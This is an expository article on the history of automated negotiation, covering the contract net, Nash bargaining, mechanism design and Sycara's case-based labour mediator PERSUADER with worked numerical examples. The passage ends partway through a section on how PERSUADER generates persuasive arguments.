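# Automated negotiation between software agents: from Sycara's PERSUADER to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's Rules of Encounter

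## What negotiation between programs meant around 1980, and the concepts it borrowed

In automated negotiation, computer programs reach agreements on behalf of the people or organisations that run them. One program makes a proposal, another accepts it or answers with a counterproposal, and the exchange ends in a deal or in failure. Around 1980, researchers in artificial intelligence used the word "negotiation" mostly for machines that worked together on a single problem. From 1985 a few of them took up the harder case of programs that serve parties who want different things, and borrowed heavily from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

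### A carpool

The example of driving children to school can introduce most of the borrowed vocabulary. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes two neighbours, here called Ann and Ben, who take their children to school each morning. Ann has three children and Ben has four. One of Ann's children goes to the same school as one of Ben's, so a single trip could serve both. To add some figures, suppose that each school is a separate ten-minute round trip and no other children share a school. Alone, Ann drives for 30 minutes and Ben for 40. Together they need six trips instead of seven, but they still have to settle who gets the ten minutes saved.

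Suppose each parent now hands the matter to an agent, a program that chooses actions for the person it represents. The agent's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that person. Here, it is the number of minutes of driving that a deal saves.

If the talks fail, Ann and Ben drive their own children as before. This is the conflict deal, and its utility is zero for both. A deal is individually rational if it gives neither agent less than the conflict deal would. A deal in which Ann makes all six trips is not individually rational, because it saves Ben 40 minutes but takes Ann 30 minutes longer. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. The conflict deal is not Pareto optimal, because if Ann took both children to the shared school, Ben would save ten minutes and Ann would lose nothing.

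Two plain divisions pass both tests, ignoring pointless swaps of equally long trips. Either Ann makes the shared trip (utility 0 for Ann, 10 for Ben) or Ben does (10 for Ann, 0 for Ben). Mixtures of the two also pass, such as alternating days or tossing a coin every morning, each of which is worth an average of 5 minutes to each parent. The negotiation set is the set of all deals that pass both tests.

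A protocol is the set of public rules governing which deals the agents may propose and in what order. The parents might take turns offering schedules, and the rules might allow take-it-or-leave-it offers or forbid coin tosses. A strategy is the private rule an agent uses to decide what to propose or accept. One strategy is to open with the deal that suits you best and concede a little after every refusal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces, and the strategy to the way a player picks the next move.

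Strategies are in equilibrium when no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the protocol lets Ann's agent make one offer, which Ben's agent then accepts or rejects. Ann's agent asks for all ten minutes, and Ben's agent accepts any offer no worse than the conflict deal. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies are in equilibrium, even though the split is lopsided.

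Longer talks do not remove the difficulty. In their lecture slides *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems*, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) consider two agents who divide a pie by alternating offers with no limit on the number of rounds. If one agent always demands a certain share and refuses everything else, the other does best to accept at once. This holds for any share, so there are infinitely many equilibria, all Pareto optimal, and equilibrium alone does not determine the split.

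### The contract net

The best-known "negotiating" programs of 1980 dealt with an easier problem. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes rules for a network of processors, or nodes, that work on one large problem with no node in overall control. As the problem is divided into parts, some nodes have tasks to hand out while others are idle. Smith called matching tasks to nodes the connection problem. The article's example comes from a simulation in which sensors and processors spread over a wide area maintain a map of vehicle traffic.

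Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it begins by broadcasting a task, which is to gather sensor data and extract the main features of the signal. The message has four parts. The first briefly describes the task and gives node 25's position. The second limits bidding to nodes that have sensors and are in the same area. The third lists what a bid must contain, which is the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The fourth is a deadline. Node 25 is now the manager of this task.

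Each eligible sensor node then ranks the announcements it has received by the manager's distance, since a nearby manager is easier to communicate with. It waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case an announcement arrives from a closer one, and then bids. Node 42's bid to node 25 gives its position and lists three sensors, two of one type and one of another.

In the last step, the award, node 25 compares the bids and picks a group of nodes that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. Its award to node 42 specifies two of the three sensors. Node 42 is now a contractor, so it does the work and reports the results. It may also split its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too.

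In Smith's protocol, a manager that gets no bids can ask the nodes to reply at once, even if only to report that they are busy, ineligible, or rank the task low. It can then wait or loosen its conditions. Bids are binding, so a node with several bids outstanding may win several contracts and have to queue them. Smith accepted this because a right of refusal would have added at least one message to every award.

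Smith gave four features of negotiation, all of which the contract net has: no central controller takes part, information flows both ways, each side judges that information from its own perspective, and agreement requires a choice by both. But the contract net has no counter-offers or prices, and a bid describes the bidder's equipment instead of the terms it would accept. Managers rank contractors by coverage and contractors rank managers by distance, but both standards are meant to help produce the same traffic map.

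Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, openly modeled their approach on a group of human experts, used to working together, who share out a large job. They wanted "benevolent problem solving behavior" from systems built from scratch for one task, and they set aside the problem of enforcing compromise between parties whose aims might conflict. The protocol depends on that choice throughout. A manager takes bids at face value, which is safe as long as the bidders have no interests apart from the network's. If the nodes belonged to rival firms, one of them could exaggerate what its sensors can do to win a profitable contract, or claim to be busy to escape a bad one, and no rule in the protocol would discourage this.

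An example from Davis and Smith shows how much depends on goodwill. Managers A and B have each announced a task, and contractors X and Y have bid on both. On a scale from 0 to 1, A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. Both managers prefer X. If A gets X and B gets Y, the ratings add up to 1.1; if A settles for Y and B gets X, they add up to 1.6. Davis and Smith saw the obstacle as a lack of information, since A does not know B's ratings and exchanging such figures before every award would clog the network. They added that imperfect matching had not seriously hurt performance in their few experiments so far. If A and B had different owners, however, A could know all four ratings and still have no reason to give up 0.1 so that B could gain 0.6.

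Other researchers of the 1980s used "negotiation" in the same cooperative sense. Susan Conry, Robert Meyer and Victor Lesser developed multistage negotiation, in which agents exchange information over several rounds about how their local choices affect one another's plans. In Edmund Durfee and Lesser's partial global planning, agents swap summaries of their plans to avoid duplicated or badly timed work. *Practical Negotiation Strategies* explains that programs with the same aims still need to negotiate because each has only a limited local view, and can therefore act in ways that are useless or harmful to the rest.

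### One designer or several

By the 1990s researchers had names for the two situations. In distributed problem solving, the system has one overall task, and a single body builds all the agents and can shape their preferences. In a multi-agent system, separate designers build the agents, each agent serves its own designer's interests, and there is no common measure of success. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of computers at two competing telephone companies, AT&T and MCI, that arrange to balance their message traffic, with each computer agreeing only to what helps its own company.

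The difference matters most for how a researcher can use a result. Someone who shows that a behaviour is good for a distributed problem solver can build it into every node. The designer of a multi-agent system cannot impose the behaviour, and can at best arrange the environment so that self-interested agents benefit from adopting it. The two kinds of system may still look alike from outside, because a single owner might make its programs compete to improve the whole system, and self-interested programs might help one another when doing so benefits them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore treat the distinction as one between research agendas, and note that people had begun to use "multiagent systems" for the entire field.

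"Selfish" has a narrow meaning in this literature. Vidal's textbook *Fundamentals of Multiagent Systems* (2006) applies the word to any agent that maximises its own utility, without implying that it wishes others harm. An agent whose utility rises when it helps others is also selfish in this sense, though its behaviour will look cooperative.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Once the agents answer to different owners, somebody has to say how they should divide a gain. The classic answer is the mathematician John Nash's. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can benefit from cooperation in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully aware of each other's tastes. He did not model the offers and counter-offers. Instead he asked what conditions a reasonable outcome ought to meet, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein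 restate as five:

1. Neither side gets less than it would without an agreement.
2. No other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
3. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
4. The units and zero points of the utility scales make no difference. Two people dividing $100 should reach the same split even if one of them counts in cents, or counts in the $10 already in the bank.
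5. Taking away deals that the two would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. If they would split 10,000 cents evenly when any split is possible, they should still split evenly when only whole dollars are.

Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all of them. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two utilities, d for a deal and c for the conflict deal. The rule is to choose the d that maximises

(u₁(d) − u₁(c)) × (u₂(d) − u₂(c)),

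the product of the two sides' gains over the conflict deal.

The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains and rescales both utilities so that each side gains exactly 1 from it, which the fourth condition permits. No available deal can now have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two sides could hold a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one, and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two sides and contains no point whose gains add up to more than 2. If every point in the square were a possible deal, the second and third conditions together would give the point (1, 1). Limiting the choice to the real deals removes only points that the two sides would not have chosen, so by the fifth condition the answer is still (1, 1).

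Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each good has a utility for each of them, so the pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack everything but the box in return for the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The table compares this with two nearby deals.

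| What Bill gives for the pen, toy and knife | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, whip, bat | 14 | 4 | 56 | 18 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat (Nash's solution) | 12 | 5 | 60 | 17 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat, box | 8 | 6 | 48 | 14 |

Maximising the sum, which would let Bill keep the ball, requires treating a unit of Bill's utility as equal to a unit of Jack's. Tripling all of Jack's numbers does not change his preferences, but it makes the sum in the first row (26) lower than the sum in the second (27). The products keep their order. Vidal raises the same objection to the rule that both sides should gain equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could have hoped for. It does not depend on the units, but it violates the fifth condition, and when the number of deals is finite, there may be no deal that fits it.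 Vidal reports no general agreement on which solution is best, and expects agent designers to find a use for all of them.

Two of Nash's assumptions cause trouble for programs. The first is that the parties can always hold a lottery between two deals, so that the possible outcomes form a continuous region without gaps. Tasks such as school trips do not divide continuously. If Ann and Ben can use only the plain divisions, the product of their gains is 0 × 10 or 10 × 0. Both are zero, so the rule cannot choose between them. A coin toss between the two divisions gives each of them an expected gain of 5, which raises the product to 25, so the rule selects the coin toss.

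The assumption that each side knows the other's tastes is harder to fix. An agent has to ask another company's agent what it wants, and that agent may lie. Suppose Jack says the knife is worth 5 to him when it is really worth 2. With the false figures, the product rule lets Jack keep the knife and give only the pen and the toy for Bill's book, whip and bat. Jack's true gain rises from 5 to 6, and Bill's falls from 12 to 8.

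### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. In the work on software agents, a mechanism is a protocol together with the strategies its designer proposes for it. It is incentive compatible if telling the truth is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying when the others are honest. For example, in a contract net with payments, a task might cost one contractor 6 and another 9. If the manager pays the lowest bidder its own bid, the cheaper contractor does best to bid just under 9, so it will spend effort guessing its rival's cost. If the manager instead pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, a rule William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the cheaper contractor gets 9 whether it bids 6 or 8. Bidding above its true cost can only lose it a profitable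 job, and bidding below can only win it a job at a loss. It therefore does best to bid honestly, though the manager pays 9 for a task that costs the contractor 6.

Under the revelation principle, if a mechanism can bring about certain outcomes indirectly, another can bring them about by asking the agents for their preferences and giving them no reason to lie. That second mechanism may not be simple, though, and simplicity matters when a small computer has to negotiate. Game theorists usually want rules with only one equilibrium, or at least only good ones, because they cannot tell people which to play. Zlotkin and Rosenschein accept rules with at least one good equilibrium, because the designers can meet beforehand and agree to build it into their agents. They also think game theory describes programs better than people, because a program's code is a complete plan for every turn a negotiation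 might take, which people rarely have.

### From 1977 to 1996

*The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) introduced the idea at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and Davis and Smith's paper appeared as a journal article in 1983. The first papers from both lines of work on agents with different interests followed at the same conference in 1985. Katia Sycara presented PERSUADER, a program that mediates labour disputes using past cases. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth presented a theory of deals that dropped the assumption of benevolent agents. From the start, Sycara studied how one party can change what another wants, whereas Rosenschein, later joined by Gilad Zlotkin, took each agent's goals as given and worked on the rules of negotiation.

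Sycara completed a doctoral thesis on PERSUADER in 1987. Zlotkin and Rosenschein published their model of postmen who exchange letters in 1989, then turned to agents with conflicting goals in 1990 and to deception in 1991. Also in 1991, Sarit Kraus and Jonathan Wilkenfeld published a model of bargaining in which delay is harmful, and Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed replacing bargaining with a voting procedure that uses taxes. In *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* (1993), Zlotkin and Rosenschein examined the settings in which an agent can benefit from lying about its tasks. Rosenschein and Zlotkin brought much of this research together in their 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*. The long journal versions took longer to appear. Zlotkin and Rosenschein submitted their article on conflicting goals, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, in May 1994,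 and it came out in October 1996.

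## PERSUADER: building a labour settlement from past cases

When a union and a company cannot agree on a new contract, they can call in a mediator, who cannot impose terms and has to find some that both sides will accept. Katia Sycara wrote PERSUADER to do this job. Her doctoral thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Resolving Adversarial Conflicts* (Sycara, 1987), gives two reasons why the job is hard. Many issues in a contract, such as the size of a pay rise, are matters of degree, so there are infinitely many possible compromises. The mediator also has to persuade the parties to give up part of what they want. PERSUADER scores compromises with utilities and generates arguments for them, but it gets most of its proposals by adapting contracts that other companies and unions have already signed.

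PERSUADER takes as input the conflicting goals of a company and its local union, on matters such as wages, pensions, holidays and management's rights, along with information about the two parties, their industry and the wider economy. It outputs either a contract that both accept or a report of failure. It stops after a fixed number of proposals, a limit that represents the date on which a real union would strike.

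Unlike the nodes in Smith's contract net, the two parties want different things. But one program plans for both and negotiates with each separately, so neither has its own agent to bargain for it.

### From an orange to a labour contract

PERSUADER came out of Janet Kolodner's research group, which was working on case-based reasoning, a method of solving a problem by recalling a similar one and adapting its solution. *The Role of Experience in Common-Sense and Expert Problem Solving* (Kolodner, 1988) illustrates the method with two sisters quarrelling over an orange. Their mother proposes that each take half. One sister objects because she needs the whole peel for baking, so the mother gives her the peel and the other sister the fruit. Later the mother reads that Egypt and Israel both want the Sinai, and that both have complained about an American suggestion to cut it in half. She remembers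 the orange and looks for the goals behind the two claims.

Robert Simpson's program MEDIATOR, the group's first case-based reasoner, dealt with disputes in which the parties want a single object. A labour contract covers many issues, and the terms on one affect what the parties will accept on another. PERSUADER's settlements almost never satisfied any goal completely. In Georgia Tech's 1989 grant report *Equipment for Artificial Intelligence*, Kolodner called PERSUADER the first case-based reasoner to work in an expert field. The group consulted a labour mediator, Professor Sherman Dallas, as Kolodner told the National Science Foundation in a 1986 letter in Georgia Tech's grant file *Extracting Information from Experience*. Kolodner added that PERSUADER had to allow for the negotiators' wish to save face and keep their power, as well as for their stated demands.

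### Finding a precedent for Thompson Inc.

PERSUADER's memory holds past negotiations and the contracts that ended them. The program can look them up by industry, location, the kind of work the union's members do, and the international union to which the local union belongs. The memory also holds impasses, Sycara's term for cases in which at least one party rejected a proposal. PERSUADER files each impasse under the disputed issue and the reason for the rejection, along with any change that resolved it.

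*Patching up Old Plans* (Sycara, 1988) describes how PERSUADER handles a dispute at Thompson Inc., a maker of airplane frames in Northern California. The union wants strict seniority, under which the longest-serving workers are promoted first and laid off last. It also wants the company to stop subcontracting, or giving work to outside firms. The table shows how the contract develops.

| Issue | Union's demand | Company's position | Ballpark plan | First proposal | After the company objects |
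|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 15% increase | No increase | 12% increase | 10.5% increase | 10.5% increase |
| Pensions | 7% increase | No increase | 5% increase | 3.5% increase | 3.5% increase |
| Subcontracting | None | Unlimited | For limited periods | For limited periods, if union members lose no work | Same |
| Promotions and layoffs | Strict seniority | Company's own criteria | Seniority and ability | Seniority and ability | Same, but key employees are exempt from the seniority rule for layoffs |

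The ideal precedent would be a contract at a competitor of the same size and structure, in the same place, with workers who do the same jobs and belong to the same international union. Industry matters most, so the program would build on a competitor's contract if it had one, but it has none for Thompson. Among contracts from similar industries, it picks the one at Baker Inc., which makes car chassis in Oregon, because its product and location are closest to Thompson's. Baker's workers got 10% on wages and 4% on pensions, and the company could subcontract for limited periods.

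The Baker contract has no terms on promotions and layoffs, so PERSUADER searches again and selects a contract from Schmidt Inc., a maker of steel cases, where these depended on both seniority and a worker's ability to do the job. The program combines the two contracts, then corrects for their differences from the ideal precedent using a library of heuristics indexed by type of difference. An "industry differential" adjusts wages when the precedent comes from another industry, and an "area differential" allows for a different cost of living. Sycara gives only their combined effect, which raises the wage increase from 10% to 12% and the pension increase from 4% to 5%. She calls the result a "ballpark" plan, the best contract the program can construct before it considers the details.

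### Critics and remembered failures

PERSUADER then runs a series of checks, which Sycara calls critics, on the ballpark plan. The order depends on how likely a party would be to reject the contract if the program skipped the check. It always checks whether the company can afford the package. Other checks cover recent losses, whether the company has traditionally paid above or below the industry average, inflation, recession, the state of the industry and region, and the local supply of labour.

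Thompson cannot afford the ballpark package. When a check finds a problem, PERSUADER looks for a past case with the same problem before it falls back on a rule. Here it finds three and selects the case of Ironside Inc., a truck-frame maker in the same area, which had negotiated over the same issues. Ironside had passed the extra cost on to its customers. That works only if customers will keep buying at a higher price, so the program checks whether this is true for airplane frames, finds that it is, and leaves the contract unchanged.

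Another check finds that Thompson has had losses of 3% in recent years. No past case fits, so PERSUADER applies a rule that subtracts half of the percentage loss from each increase. The wage increase falls from 12% to 10.5%, and the pension increase from 5% to 3.5%. The rule is rather crude, since it removes an eighth of the wage increase but almost a third of the pension increase. Sycara gives no reason for treating the two so differently.

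Before proposing the contract, PERSUADER searches its memory for similar terms that have failed, and finds a case involving a subcontracting clause like Thompson's. The company had hired subcontractors instead of recalling workers it had laid off, and the union had filed a grievance, a formal complaint that the company was breaking the contract. The arbitrator, an outsider with the authority to settle such complaints, rejected the grievance because the clause limited only how long subcontracting could last, but set out wording that would have protected the union. PERSUADER copies that wording into Thompson's contract, so that the company may subcontract only for limited periods and only when union members clearly lose no work as a result.

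Other case-based planners of the time, such as Kristian Hammond's recipe planner CHEF, tried to anticipate failures before they began to plan. Sycara put this search at the end because nobody can tell at the start what form a compromise will take. A past failure can be useful even without a known remedy, since the program can still use it to predict trouble.

### When a party says no

If both parties accept the contract, PERSUADER stores it as a success. If one refuses, the program first tries to change that party's mind, and rewrites the contract only when it has no applicable arguments left. Sycara had it argue first because a change made to please one side may lose the consent of the other.

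Thompson objects to the seniority clause because many of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. PERSUADER searches for past impasses over seniority and key employees, finds two, and picks the one with the same industry, area and job classification. The remedy in that case was to exempt key employees from the seniority rule for layoffs and let the company decide who they are. PERSUADER writes this exception into Thompson's contract.

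A repair must raise the objecting party's satisfaction by more than it lowers the satisfaction of a party that had already agreed. Without this test, the program could keep making changes that bring agreement no closer. Sycara gives no satisfaction figures for the Thompson repair, and the example ends before the union replies. The union would probably object, since it asked for strict seniority and the new clause lets the company exempt anyone it likes from the layoff rule.

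An earlier version of the same story has a more believable ending, in which the union gets something for its concession. *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (1985), which Sycara wrote under the earlier surname Sycara-Cyranski, describes a textile company called Yellow-Jackets. The mediator argues that seniority improves morale and so makes the plant more efficient. The company answers that it would lose key employees who are junior. The mediator then recalls a settlement in which the union accepted an exception for key employees in exchange for "superseniority" for union officers and stewards, which puts them ahead of longer-serving workers. The company agrees. Kolodner's 1989 report mentions heuristics for finding this kind of compensation. After a change that favours one side, PERSUADER looks for a second change that will keep the contract acceptable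 to the other side.

When a party rejects a proposal, PERSUADER gets the reason from that party. Hammond's CHEF explained its failures using rules about causes and effects, but Sycara argued that no such rules exist for labour disputes, where a rejection depends partly on the quirks of the people involved. Relying on the party's reason is sensible if the party is honest, but the repair step does not check. Thompson, for example, would benefit from calling its employees "key" whether they are or not. This problem never arises in a simulation but would arise at once with real companies, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein later made such false reports one of their main subjects.

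### Why Sycara used cases

In the 1980s, a programmer could have tried to automate mediation with a mathematical model of the dispute or with an expert system, a program that applies a large set of rules taken from specialists. Sycara (1990), in *Dispute Mediation*, objected that the existing mathematical models were inflexible and unusable by practitioners. They also needed information that a mediator rarely has. Sycara (1988), in *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation*, pointed out that earlier research on agents with conflicting goals had assumed well-specified goals, a complete list of subgoals and known utilities. In a labour dispute, the goals are vague, the list of subgoals has no end, and the utilities are uncertain.

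A signed contract avoids part of this difficulty. Two parties with similar concerns have already weighed wages against pensions and job security, and the terms reflect how those issues affect one another, even if nobody can write down a theory of it. Sycara also thought that a precedent would persuade the parties better than a rule would. A union may well care more that workers at a similar plant accepted 10% than that a program has a formula. The collection of cases also grows with use, because PERSUADER keeps both its successes and its failures, whereas an expert system typically solves each problem from scratch and discards the solution. *Machine Learning for Intelligent Support of Conflict Resolution* (Sycara, 1993) makes this point central to its case for the method.

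The Thompson example only partly supports these arguments. Past cases supplied the starting figures and the wording of the clauses, but every later change to the figures came from a rule. The differentials raised the figures and the rule about losses cut them. Ironside's, the only case that concerned the cost of the package, did not change them.

Combining contracts also weakens the argument about interactions. Schmidt's union may have accepted a softer seniority clause because it got higher wages. Once PERSUADER moves that clause into a contract with Baker's wages, no union and company have agreed to the whole package. The critics may catch some of the problems, but only with the kind of general knowledge that the cases were meant to replace.

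Cases also take a lot of work to collect. *Sycara (1991) Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (2009), a blog post by a researcher who had read Sycara's later article of that name, reports that filling the memory took nine months. The material came from writings on labour relations, published arbitration awards, two human experts and the program's own learning. Kolodner listed several problems that the whole group still had to solve, including how to index cases so that the program retrieves the best ones, and which cases to keep so that it does not have too many.

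### Changing what the parties are negotiating about

When PERSUADER has no suitable precedent, it can build a contract from scratch using the parties' utilities, a procedure Sycara called preference analysis. But some disputes are so unusual that an ordinary contract would not solve them, however well balanced. Kolodner's example is a company whose managers are running it badly. A general remedy for mismanagement is to appoint someone to oversee the managers, which in a labour dispute could mean giving union members seats on the board. PERSUADER stores general remedies like this in what *Finding Creative Solutions in Adversarial Impasses* (Sycara, 1987) calls Situational Assessment Packets, which describe types of conflict by how the parties' goals interact and who is to blame.

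The mediator can introduce board seats as a new issue even if neither the union nor the company has proposed them. Sycara's *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (1991) develops this idea into a general way to break deadlocks. In restructuring, the mediator can add, drop or replace issues, whereas an ordinary repair changes the terms on an issue that the parties are already discussing.

To find candidates, the program needs a model of the reasons behind each party's demands. Sycara's 1985 paper represents these as a goal tree. A typical company's tree has higher profit at the top, and the next level contains the ways to raise it, lower production costs and higher sales. The ways to lower production costs come below that, including lower labour costs and, further down, lower wages. The tree also contains less obvious goals, such as automation and a good public image. Each goal has a weight,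 which varies from company to company.

Suppose talks have stalled because the company will not raise wages. The tree shows that the company cares about wages mainly because of production costs, so a mediator can look for other ways to reduce them. If the union had no strong objection to new machinery, the mediator could add automation to the talks and offer the company more freedom on that issue in exchange for the wage increase. A mediator can also remove an issue from the talks. If a union opposes subcontracting only because it fears for its members' jobs, a job guarantee may persuade it to withdraw the demand. The superseniority clause at Yellow-Jackets is a small restructuring, since it adds a benefit for union officers to settle a dispute about key employees.

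Nash's bargaining solution, by contrast, takes the set of possible deals as given and picks one. When wages are the only issue, the company loses whatever the union gains. Adding an issue that matters more to one side than to the other creates new deals, some of which may be better for both sides than any earlier deal. Game theory can describe the larger set once somebody has thought of the extra issue, but it offers little help in thinking of it. PERSUADER gets its suggestions from the goal trees and earlier negotiations.

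The quality of the suggestions depends on the accuracy of the trees. For a party it has not met before, PERSUADER starts with a standard tree or copies one from a similar party, then corrects the tree when the party explains a refusal. A company that cares more about control than cost would have little use for the automation deal, and the program might need several rejected proposals to correct its tree.

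### How well it worked

In the tests that Sycara and Kolodner described, Sycara gave PERSUADER invented disputes to solve, and no real union or company negotiated through it. Sycara's thesis describes "hypothetical labor negotiations", and Sycara (1990), in *Negotiation Planning*, describes simulated ones. Kolodner wrote that the program received "simulated feedback" from both parties. Its memory did contain real material, including the published arbitration awards.

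Kolodner also wrote that PERSUADER resolves disputes much as a human mediator does. Kolodner based this on the program's design and the group's conversations with experts; Kolodner's reports to the Army Research Office include no measurements. *Patching up Old Plans* also contains no test beyond the Thompson example. The researcher who blogged about the 1991 article in 2009 searched several of Sycara's papers for signs that the program had been used or evaluated in the real world, and found no mention of an evaluation. The article seemed to refer to real disputes, but the researcher could not tell whether PERSUADER had taken part in them or had worked on them afterwards. There is no known comparison of its contracts with real settlements or with what human mediators would have proposed.

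The demonstration shows that Sycara had described the steps of mediation precisely enough for a computer to carry them out, with each step producing output the next could use. This was not obvious in advance, because mediation involves many conflicting goals and there was little theory to guide it. According to Kolodner's 1989 report, no other problem-solving program had attempted this kind of compromise.

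It gives much less evidence of whether the settlements were any good, as the Thompson example shows. The company has been losing money and wants to give no increase, yet when it receives a proposal to raise wages by 10.5%, it objects only to the seniority clause, for which the program's memory happens to hold two matching impasses. A real company would probably have objected to the wages first. Because the researcher supplies the simulated parties' objections, they can exercise each part of the program without raising any difficulty that its author did not foresee.

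Sycara could have tested PERSUADER more rigorously by taking disputes that had already ended, hiding the final contracts, and comparing them with the program's proposals. A match would have shown that the program could propose terms that parties accept, though not that those terms were fair, since real settlements also reflect which side could better survive a strike. Sycara could also have given the same files to experienced mediators and had other practitioners judge all the proposals without knowing which came from the program. Running PERSUADER with its rules alone would have shown what the cases contributed. And if the program improved with experience, it should have needed fewer proposals per dispute as its memory grew, which Sycara could have tested even with simulated parties.

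## PERSUADER: measuring compromises and changing minds

PERSUADER takes most of its proposals from contracts that other parties have signed, but those contracts cannot show how much a particular union would mind losing two points of a wage increase. To estimate that, the program calculates each party's utility for every contract it considers. *Utility Theory in Conflict Resolution* (Sycara, 1988) describes using these numbers to build a compromise, check whether a revised contract improves on a rejected one, and work out how effective an argument would be. Nash's bargaining solution also compares deals by their utilities but takes those utilities as given, while PERSUADER tries to change them.

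### Scoring a contract

Sycara based the scores on multi-attribute utility theory, a method for decisions in which several things are at stake. In the simplest version, an analyst scores an outcome on each issue, multiplies each score by a weight for the importance of the issue, and adds up the results:

U = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the party's score for the terms on the first issue, and w₁ is the weight the party gives that issue. The weights add up to 1.

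In an invented dispute, a union and a company negotiate over a wage increase of 0 to 10% and the number of weeks a year, from 0 to 20, in which the company may subcontract. Both sides score each issue from 0 to 100. Each percentage point on wages adds 10 to the union's wage score and takes 10 from the company's. Each week of subcontracting adds 5 to the company's subcontracting score and takes 5 from the union's. The union weights wages at 0.7 and subcontracting at 0.3, while the company weights them at 0.4 and 0.6.

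| Contract | Union's utility | Company's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10 weeks | 50 | 50 |
| 8%, 16 weeks | 62 | 56 |
| 5%, 14 weeks | 44 | 62 |
| 3%, 10 weeks | 36 | 58 |

Splitting the difference on both issues gives each side 50. The second contract is better for both, because each side gains on the issue it cares about more. Kolodner reports that PERSUADER also used its preference analysis to judge trade-offs like this one and compare candidate contracts.

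A plain weighted sum assumes that the value of one term does not depend on the others. But a union may mind subcontracting much less once its members have a job guarantee, and the formula cannot represent this unless the analyst treats the two terms as a single issue. Sycara used past contracts because they reflect how issues affect one another, so a weighted sum could lead PERSUADER to reject a good precedent by leaving out the interaction that made it work.

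### The repair test in numbers

Suppose the union accepts the first contract in the table and the company refuses it. PERSUADER considers two repairs. Allowing 14 weeks of subcontracting instead of 10 raises the company's utility by 12 and lowers the union's by 6. Cutting the wage increase to 3% raises the company's by 8 and lowers the union's by 14. Only the subcontracting change passes the program's test, because the company gains more from it than the union loses.

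Every repair that passes also raises the sum of the two utilities. As long as the utility functions stay the same, the program therefore cannot return to an earlier contract, because that contract would have a lower sum.

But the test can also block an agreement. Suppose the company will sign only a contract worth at least 65 to it, and the union only one worth at least 50. The proposed contract is a 10% increase with 20 weeks of subcontracting, worth 70 to the union and 60 to the company. Cutting the increase to 8% would give the union 56 and the company 68, and both would sign. But this repair fails the test, because the company gains only 8 and the union loses 14. With subcontracting already at its maximum, no other repair passes either.

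The test also depends on the units, a problem Nash's fourth condition was meant to avoid. If an analyst had scored the union from 0 to 300, the extra weeks of subcontracting would lower its score by 18, and the repair would fail the test. Scoring both sides from 0 to 100 fixes the units, but it assumes that the best possible contract is worth as much to one side as to the other.

### Persuasion as a change in utility

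A repair changes the contract to raise a party's utility for it, while an argument aims to raise that utility without changing the contract. Sycara-Cyranski's mediator can do this by changing either how important an issue is to the party or how good the party thinks the proposed terms are.

Suppose a different company, in a weaker position, has accepted a 4% increase with 6 weeks of subcontracting. The union scores this contract at 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 = 49, and still refuses anything below 50. If the mediator convinces the union that protecting its members' work matters more than pay, and the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the same contract is worth 58. The mediator could instead convince the union that 4% is a good increase this year. If that raises the union's wage score from 40 to 60, the contract is worth 63 under the original weights. The company's utility does not change in either case.

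The mediator can try to change how important an issue is to a party by pointing to unpleasant consequences of the party's demand, offering an alternative, or producing evidence that the proposal serves one of the party's important goals. It can try to change the party's view of the terms by citing a contract in which that party accepted something similar, or settlements that similar parties have reached. In Sycara-Cyranski's example, a union calls an extra 10 cents an hour in health benefits too low. The mediator responds with contracts that gave the same increase or a smaller one, since people judge whether a figure is low by what others have agreed to.

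### Finding a threat

*Arguments of Persuasion in Labour Mediation* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985) shows how a program can find arguments about economic quantities by searching goal trees, the diagrams of each party's aims that PERSUADER also uses to find new issues. A program could run this search when, for example, a union has refused a wage offer and wants more.

1. Start at wages in the company's tree and follow the links upward. Higher wages raise labour costs, which raise production costs, which reduce profits.
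2. Look for other ways in which the company could protect its profits. It could employ fewer people, cut fringe benefits, subcontract more work or buy machines.
3. Check which of these would damage a goal that the union values more than the extra pay. If the union cares most about keeping its members in work, layoffs qualify.

The mediator can now warn the union that if the company has to pay more, it will become uncompetitive and lay off workers. A threat to fringe benefits would not work on a union that cares less about them than about wages.

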